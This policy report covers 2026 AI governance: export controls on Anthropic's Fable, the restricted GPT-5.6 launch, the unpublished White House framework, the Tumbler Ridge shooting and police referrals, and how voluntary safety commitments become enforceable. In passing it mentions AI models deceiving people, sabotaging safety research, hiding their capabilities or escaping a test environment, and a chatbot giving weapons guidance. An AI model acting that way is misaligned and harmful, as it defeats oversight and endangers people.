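These promises had more force than the 2024 memorandum. In its letter lifting the controls, the Commerce Department cited Anthropic's commitments as its reason, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The commitments included working with the government on how to release current and future models. The department reserved the right to require licenses again if Anthropic broke its commitments.

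The legal basis for the controls is doubtful. Export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a person who uses Fable sees only the model's answers, not its weights. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, the department has said that potential access alone does not count as a release. The department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but the planned entry for model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded. No court ruled on the question because Anthropic complied and the dispute ended within three weeks.

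### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before the Fable dispute was over, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to give only a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6 at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

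Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing them. Axios' source described the companies as government-approved, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that OpenAI had told the government they were taking part. OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems.

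CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved a wide launch on 9 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made many changes during the talks but did not describe them, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the two-week delay made the model safer. The changes could have fixed a serious weakness or merely made the filters stricter.

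### Whether this is a licensing system

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing, meaning that it works like licensing although no law establishes it. His October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), lists what the public still doesn't know about the administration's framework, including which models it covers and who has access to it.

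Conner argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the administration now decides, without authorization from Congress, what standards a powerful model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. Conner acknowledged that no single step amounts to licensing, but argued that after the Fable withdrawal, every developer knows what can happen to a company that displeases the government and so will treat a request as an order.

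Conner thinks secrecy makes the problem worse because nobody could detect favoritism. An administration could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other, or hold up one company's launch while a rival went ahead. Conner presents these abuses as hypothetical and gives no evidence that either has happened.

The same conclusion has support on the right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation published on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, called the June order an involuntary licensing regime in practice. Fortune (2026) described officials as making up opaque rules as they went. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, because the government had acted after the launch and without clear criteria.

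The White House rejects the description. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official also said the June order bars any compulsory licensing.

The order only rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for a licensing requirement. It doesn't stop the Commerce Department from using export-control law, as the department did to Anthropic. A developer also couldn't sue under the order, because its final section says that it creates no enforceable rights.

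Some evidence supports the administration's claim that no approval was needed. Anthropic launched Fable without a formal license, and OpenAI was already working with officials on GPT-5.6 before Fable was withdrawn, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its cooperation. But Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6, which is hard to reconcile with the administration's claim.

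American AI developers don't face an ordinary licensing law, which would make it an offense to release a product without permission. But they could lose a product days after launch, with no published standard to meet and no deadline by which officials must decide. For a company planning a launch, this may be worse than needing a license, since a company with a license at least knows when it can safely go ahead.

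Many critics accept that the government could have the power to stop a release. Conner thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in a statute. The bills now before Congress are separate from the voluntary framework, which officials have written without such a statute.

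### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished.

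Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In September the group narrowed its request to the framework, the terms on which companies join a government cybersecurity clearinghouse, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the program.

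On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any records on the AI testing framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the office had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages. The office's index lists the framework as a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government invoked exemptions that protect classified information, material that another statute makes secret, and internal deliberations or legal advice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

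The government has a reasonable case for keeping some of the seven pages secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers would learn which skills officials fear most. The case seems weaker for the other rules, such as how long the government may keep a model and what happens if the company and the testers disagree, because a company can't show that officials broke rules it has never seen.

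The secrecy also matters abroad. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The British institute helped test Fable before its June launch, when the framework did not yet exist. If the framework requires American approval for such tests, Britain could lose early access to models its citizens will soon use, even though its agreements with the companies haven't changed.

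### The warning about weak cryptography

Developers sometimes have to warn governments about something a model has discovered rather than the model itself. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and told the US government before telling the public.

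The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

On 2 December, before the announcement, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the newer standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, though it too saw no immediate threat.

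Security researchers normally report a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publish the details later. A flaw in a cryptographic algorithm is harder to fix than one in a single program, because banks, browsers, phones and government networks all use the same algorithms and have to replace them separately. A government can warn the most important users first and set new standards for the rest. But the NSA also breaks codes to gather intelligence, so a private warning could give it a new way to spy as well as a reason to strengthen American networks.

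The weaknesses may not stay secret for long. If two companies found them independently, a third developer or a foreign government might soon do the same. While the details are secret, people who rely on the affected algorithms can't judge their own risk. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the news, although the *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit.

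No reporting law clearly required the companies to warn the US government. A mathematical discovery doesn't injure anyone or deceive a developer, so it isn't a critical safety incident under California law. It isn't a serious incident under the EU AI Act unless it leads to one of the harms the Act lists. If either company assessed whether its internal model could cause a catastrophe by breaking encryption, California would be entitled to a summary, but possibly not until months later. New York's law had not yet taken effect, and the White House accord of September is voluntary.

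Anthropic's position was slightly different from OpenAI's because of the export-control dispute. The Commerce Department had lifted its controls in June partly because Anthropic agreed to detect and report security risks. It is unclear whether that agreement covers a weakness in other people's cryptography found by an unreleased Anthropic model. A cautious Anthropic lawyer would probably have assumed that it did, since the department could respond to a broken promise by restricting Anthropic's models again.

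## Reporting dangerous users to the police

When an AI company thinks a user may hurt someone, it has to decide whether to refer the user to the police. A police referral gives law enforcement the user's details and often some of the user's messages. The incident-reporting laws cover what a model has done, so they don't settle when to report a user. For threats of violence, companies in North America mostly follow rules they have written themselves. A school shooting in Canada in February 2026 drew attention to one company's rules.

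### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the company's usage policies and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for "furtherance of violent activities" but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

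The Associated Press' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI safety representatives summoned to Canada after school shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI referred users to the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the company found no credible or imminent planning in this account. The *Wall Street Journal*, which first reported the story, wrote that about a dozen employees had debated whether to inform the police.

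On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after it learned of the attack.

Police already knew Van Rootselaar from earlier contacts over her mental health, information OpenAI lacked, but they had never seen the messages OpenAI had. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia's government asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is plausible, but the attack came eight months after the ban, and nobody can know what officers would have done with a tip in June.

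### The meeting in Ottawa

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's "senior safety team" from the United States after reading the news reports. He and three other ministers, Sean Fraser (justice), Gary Anandasangaree (public safety) and Marc Miller (culture), met the team on the evening of 24 February.

OpenAI sent seven people. Fortune (2026) names only Chan Park, whom it calls the company's head of policy, so it is unclear how many of the others worked on safety.

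The ministers wanted to know how OpenAI's safety procedures worked and how the company decided which cases to send to the police. They did not discuss the details of the shooting because the RCMP was still investigating it, and Solomon said he wasn't asking for Van Rootselaar's messages. The ministers could therefore judge whether OpenAI's threshold for reporting users was too high, but not whether its staff had applied it sensibly.

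Solomon said afterwards that officials were disappointed because OpenAI had presented no "substantial new safety measures", according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). The company promised to return with more concrete proposals. Fraser warned that the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not make them very quickly.

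Solomon also said he expected companies to report credible warning signs quickly when public safety was at stake, rather than review them internally. But companies can't avoid some internal review, because someone has to decide which signs are credible.

### What OpenAI changed

Two days later, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, replied in a letter to Solomon that the company had already made its referral criteria more flexible. The new criteria allow for the possibility that a user is dangerous even if they haven't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. Mental health and behavioral experts also help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

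After the change, OpenAI still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but reviewers can infer one from less explicit evidence. Someone who seems likely to become violent sometime in the next few years might still not meet that standard.

O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", which could mean that OpenAI relaxed its criteria before the attack. If so, Van Rootselaar met the criteria for a report while she was still alive, but OpenAI had not reviewed the accounts it had already closed. It also isn't clear why the ministers left the meeting thinking they had heard nothing substantial. Either OpenAI's representatives explained the new criteria badly, or the ministers wanted much more.

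O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return missed the account, and the company found it only after her name became public. It then shared it with the police. Banning a dangerous user without telling anyone can therefore achieve little, because the person may return under another email address while the company believes it has dealt with the problem.

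OpenAI made several promises in the letter:

- to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, so that referrals reach them quickly
- to improve its detection of banned users who open new accounts
- to reassess periodically the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence
- to direct users in distress to help in their own area

The police contact speeds up a referral once OpenAI has decided to make one. It doesn't give the police any say in that decision.

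Solomon then had a video call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 4 March. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Altman agreed to further changes. Solomon said one change was that OpenAI would apply its new standards retroactively and review accounts it had flagged earlier, according to a Global News item reposted with National Post's *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). In the spring, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

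All of this concerned only OpenAI. When the company sent its letter, Solomon's government had not yet met Google, Meta or Anthropic about their rules but intended to, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

### What American law requires

American law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it on their services. They must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police. Since 2024, providers have also had to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. The law does not require providers to search for such material.

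There is no equivalent federal duty to report threats of violence. One reason may be that threats are harder to assess than images of child abuse. Such an image is usually illegal whatever the user meant by it, but a conversation about a shooting could come from a future attacker, a novelist, a frightened student or someone who is briefly angry.

For threats, the law mainly determines what a provider *may* disclose. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from revealing what the messages contain. Under an emergency exception, a provider may give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A company that relies on this exception has a reason to wait until a threat looks urgent, which might partly explain why OpenAI's threshold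 required an imminent risk.

The act's definition of a government body also limits the exception to American ones. A company relying on the exception to warn the RCMP would be legally safer going through the FBI. That takes longer, which matters most in an emergency.

The act may not cover chatbots, because Congress wrote it for services that carry or store people's messages. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applied to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She was deciding whether to keep court documents secret, so her finding doesn't settle the question for every chatbot. If other courts agree with her, companies won't need the emergency exception to call the police. The same argument might weaken the duty to report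 child abuse material, because the law that imposes it takes its definition of a provider from the same group of statutes.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unclear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

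### The lawsuits

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California, and 30 more plaintiffs, including teachers and students from the school, followed in September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's government filed its own lawsuit on 21 September. Premier David Eby had earlier blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation.

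OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in Canada. In motions filed in September, it said British Columbia's courts were best suited to questions about the province's police, schools, mental health treatment and gun rules, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026).

On 7 December, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company contrasted itself with a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". California law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence, but in 1976 the state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient threatens.

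OpenAI can point out that a therapist knows the patient, has professional training and can usually identify a potential victim to warn. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI had reviewers whose job included deciding when to call the police, so it had taken on some responsibility for making that decision carefully. But if a court held OpenAI liable because its staff had looked at the account, another company might decide it is safer not to look.

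OpenAI's position in court is consistent with Altman's apology, because a company can regret a decision that the law allowed. But that position means that OpenAI's promises to Canada are voluntary, since the company says no law required it to make a referral.

The phone call is only part of the case. Judge Corley wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. The chat logs also include "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures support its claim that the safeguards often worked, but they also suggest that its systems detected many warning signs. The published figures don't show how many of those came from the second account.

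British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Judge Corley ordered the release of most of the logs on 8 December, almost ten months after the shooting, but withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives.

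The province's privacy commissioner has had no more success. The office asked OpenAI in February for information about its policies and its dealings with Van Rootselaar, opened an investigation in June after the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce documents. OpenAI has asked the province's supreme court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The company may have sound objections to the order's scope, but the challenge is hard to reconcile with its argument in California that British Columbia is the right place to examine the case.

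The commissioner has not published any findings. The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its answers could influence behavior, so it may not resolve whether OpenAI should have called the police.

### Canada's proposed law

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and large chatbot services. Despite the ministers' warnings in February, the bill would not require chatbot companies to report dangerous users.

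The first-reading text, published by the Parliament of Canada, would instead require the commission to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP of content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This test is broader than OpenAI's because it doesn't require the danger to be imminent. The guidelines wouldn't bind companies as a statutory duty would, but a plaintiff could cite them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

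Each regulated chatbot company would also have to file a digital safety plan with the commission. The plan would cover:

- the criteria and procedures, if any, that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police
- how many times it notified them
- which police forces it notified, and in what circumstances

The company would publish a version of the plan that leaves out the circumstances of each referral and anything else that could harm a criminal investigation. The words "if any" mean a company could have no criteria, but it would have to say so publicly.

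If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. This might help a user who is close to violence but still willing to talk. It would do less to stop a determined attacker, who can close the window or describe the plan as fiction.

The bill also states that companies don't have to search their services for harmful content. A company that monitored conversations closely would therefore find more cases to consider under the guidelines than one that didn't monitor them.

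The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia wanted the bill to go further. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions* argues that it already goes too far, because unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to be overcautious. That objection is stronger for the bill's binding duties than for the guidelines on calling the police.

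None of this will take effect soon. Parliament had not passed the bill by 19 November, when experts were urging MPs to do so, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). If it passes, the new regulator will probably take 18 months to set up, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

### Whether to make reporting compulsory

Eby wants a national threshold above which AI companies must call the police. He argues that a clear rule would protect the public, and would protect companies from privacy complaints because they would be following the law. It would also make outcomes depend less on which chatbot a dangerous person uses. At present, two companies could see the same messages and make opposite decisions without either breaking a rule.

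Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, supports considering a duty to report dangerous users to the police but warns that it would be hard to write. She thinks companies should tell the police about a threat that seriously worries them even if it isn't imminent. But she says the police don't have the capacity to receive every suspicion. Canada considered a reporting requirement for online services in 2021 and dropped it after strong opposition.

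Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues against wider reporting in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. He warns that low thresholds could expose harmless people to police investigations "or worse", and that companies would have to watch their users more closely to comply. He also doubts that the duty would stop at chatbots, since technology companies handle almost everything people write, including emails and private documents. Fraser gave some support to this worry in February, when he said the government needed to know "what conversations are taking place that law enforcement is currently blind to".

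Geist would start by making companies publish their rules for escalating a case and how many disclosures they make to the police each year. If the rules proved too strict, the government could write uniform ones. He thinks people should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. Bill C-34 is closer to his proposal than to Eby's, although its guidelines could become the standard Eby wants.

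Transparency has limits. If OpenAI had published its reporting threshold in 2025, experts might have criticized the emphasis on imminence before anyone died. But the public still wouldn't have known about Van Rootselaar's account, and a yearly total of reports can't show whether the company reported the right people.

Dangerous users are hard to identify partly because they are so rare. Suppose a company's software flags 1 million users for violent conversations in a year, and ten of them will attack someone. A reviewer reads every case and correctly reports 90% of the attackers, but also wrongly reports 1% of the harmless users. The police would then receive reports on 9 attackers and about 10,000 harmless users.

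The reviewer catches nine of the ten attackers but also wrongly flags one percent of the other 999,990 users, or about 10,000 people. The police therefore receive roughly 10,009 names, and only about one in 1,100 belongs to an attacker. If officers spent five hours on each name, they would need about 50,000 hours, or a full year's work for about 25 officers. The table compares this reviewer with two others.

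| Reviewer (hypothetical) | Attackers reported | Attackers missed | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of attackers, wrongly reports 1% of others | 9 | 1 | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,112 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly reports 0.1% | 9 | 1 | About 1,000 | 1 in 112 |
| Catches 50%, wrongly reports 0.01% | 5 | 5 | About 100 | 1 in 21 |

The second reviewer is ten times better at clearing harmless people but still sends the police more than a hundred names for each attacker. The third, which resembles a company with a strict threshold, sends the police much more useful reports but misses half of the attackers. A mistaken report can also do serious harm, for instance if armed officers arrive at the home of a teenager who was writing a story. People who fear such a visit may stop telling a chatbot, or anyone else, about violent thoughts they need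 help with.

The example doesn't fully excuse OpenAI's decision, however. By the time OpenAI decided against a referral, reviewers had read Van Rootselaar's messages and concluded that she was using ChatGPT to further violence, and about a dozen people had debated the case. Few accounts can get that far, and the proportion of dangerous users among them is probably much higher than one in 100,000. A legal duty to report only such cases would produce far fewer false alarms than a duty to report everything the software flagged.

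The police can also narrow down a list in ways a company can't. Suppose their records contained something worrying about six of the nine attackers the first reviewer reported, and about 2% of the harmless users. A records check would reduce 10,009 names to about 206, of whom roughly one in 34 would be an attacker. Van Rootselaar's earlier contacts with the police might have made her stand out in such a check. But officers would look up some 10,000 innocent people because of what they had typed to a chatbot, and would miss the three attackers with nothing worrying on record.

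## How voluntary commitments become enforceable

OpenAI's promises to Canada are voluntary, as were most of the safety promises AI companies made before 2025. A company can usually drop such a promise without penalty. But the promise can become enforceable if a statute requires the company to keep promises it has published, or if the company misleads customers about the promise or repeats it in an agreement with an authority.

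### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight safety commitments at the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to test models before release with outside help, protect unreleased model weights, and share information about risks with governments and each other. The commitments set no date for sharing that information and named no agency to receive it, so a company that briefed one official a year could plausibly claim to have complied.

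The companies meant their White House voluntary commitments to last until regulations covered much the same subjects. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* still listed them among the "building blocks" for a national system.

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Several companies missed the deadline without penalty, but the frameworks that were published gave legislators in California and New York a basis for legislation.

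### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, though Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch that day.

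Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the model.
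2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord has no penalties, and Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Trump replied "Because they're outstanding people" when a reporter asked why tech leaders should be trusted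 to regulate themselves.

None of the four layers requires a company to report to the government. If an auditor found that a model could escape its test environment, the auditor would tell the board committee, and the company would decide whether to tell anyone else. Like the accord, the EU's Code of Practice separates the people who run the controls from those who check them, but under the Code the AI Office sees the results in the Model Report.

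The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies met the White House task force and agreed on some dates.

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| To set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| To engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| To announce a dated plan for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| To adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
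| To try to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Only the announcement about technical controls will give officials new written information, and they will probably read it when everyone else does. The promise about the board committee is weaker than the others because the companies "will aim to" hold that meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

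Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, start the audit in the summer and still meet its deadline. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards, so the first auditors may have to work without a common standard.

The accord could still have some legal effect inside the companies. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, shareholders can sue directors who consciously ignore serious warnings. Such cases are hard to win, but a written auditor's report would make it difficult for a board to claim it had not been told about a problem.

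### Breaking a published framework

California's SB 53 gives legal force to a company's own promises. A large frontier developer must follow the safety framework it publishes. It also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following the framework. The act makes an exception for a misleading statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for breaking the framework.

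If a company misses the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor and admits it, it has broken a promise but probably not the law. If it falsely claims to have hired one, the attorney general could argue that it made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If its published framework promised an auditor by 31 December, missing that date would break SB 53 even if the company admitted it.

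SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework and therefore the law, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

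The framework requires special safeguards meant to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

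Critics disputed both parts of this defense. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests while it develops better ones.

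If the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI's good faith would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, though it might protect the company's statements about compliance. If OpenAI is right, the attorney general would have to show that OpenAI's judgment about autonomy was wrong or unreasonable, and most of the evidence would come from tests that the company chose and ran.

The state would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was binding under SB 53. OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework, and a company can argue that only the document it publishes to comply with the act has legal force. That argument would be weaker if the compliance document relied on the Preparedness Framework for its risk levels and safeguards.

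The complaint has had no public outcome. In February, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not announced any enforcement action over the model since. The Midas Project can't sue OpenAI under SB 53.

Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to choose a safety plan, be honest about it, and either follow it or change it. The dispute suggests that even these requirements may be hard to enforce when a company writes and interprets its own plan.

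### Misleading customers

Consumer-protection law can apply to promises that SB 53 doesn't cover, including promises about smaller models or less catastrophic harms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. The FTC must generally show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions, but it doesn't have to show that anyone was physically hurt.

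Facebook's privacy promises show how a voluntary statement can become binding in two stages. In 2011, the company settled FTC charges that it had broken promises to its users about their data. It paid no fine, but the settlement led to an order that carried penalties for violations. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had violated that order. An AI company that exaggerated its safety testing could likewise be placed under an order and then penalized for violating it.

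Safety promises are often harder to enforce under this law than privacy promises. A bank might choose a model because its developer promised independent security audits, and it could reasonably feel cheated if no audit took place. But few people choose a chatbot because its developer promised to pause training in an emergency, so a court might decide that the promise did not matter to customers. A promise that a company "will" hire an auditor is also easier to enforce than one that it will "aim to" have a committee meet.

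California's November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, so it should help show how far state law reaches. At the federal level, the same officials may have to choose between encouraging companies and suing them. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord, and he attended the December meeting where the companies set their deadlines.

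### Agreements with an authority

OpenAI accepted some binding safety commitments in 2025 because it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to block its plan to become a more conventional company. They had a say in the plan because a charity controlled OpenAI's business, and state attorneys general supervise charitable assets.

As part of the settlement, OpenAI kept its Safety and Security Committee under the charity's board. On safety and security, the business's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could ask a court to enforce the agreement, these commitments are much firmer than ones made only in a blog post.

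The agreement mostly controls who makes a decision and what they may consider. It doesn't specify when the committee should stop a model. If the members wrongly concluded from the evidence that a release was safe, OpenAI might still have kept every promise in the agreement. Bonta would have a stronger case if the directors had released the model because of shareholders' interests, though he would need minutes, emails or a witness to prove that.

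This route depends on an official being able to block something a company badly wants, which is unusual. Google and Meta, for example, have never had to ask an attorney general to approve the conversion of an AI charity. In the closest recent parallel, the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 and linked that decision to several promises by the company.

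Once a company signs the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office judges the company mainly by whether it follows the Code, even though signing doesn't turn the Code into law. A signatory that quietly stopped running a test it had promised would have trouble arguing that the test was unnecessary.

### Companies can rewrite their own rules

A law that makes companies follow their frameworks can't do much if the companies change them when following them becomes inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades leading AI companies on safety, found in its 2026 AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as models approached certain red lines. KQED reported the finding in July. All four had made the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control, with Google signing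 for DeepMind.

KQED's article doesn't include the companies' explanations, but several of them have defended more flexible rules elsewhere:

- Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe.
- OpenAI reserved the right in April 2025 to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, admit the change publicly and make sure it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
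- Google DeepMind described its safeguards in 2025 as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they would protect society properly only if other developers provided similar protection.

Meta's reasons are less clear. In its 2025 framework, the company did promise to stop developing a model if it found a critical risk that it couldn't reduce.

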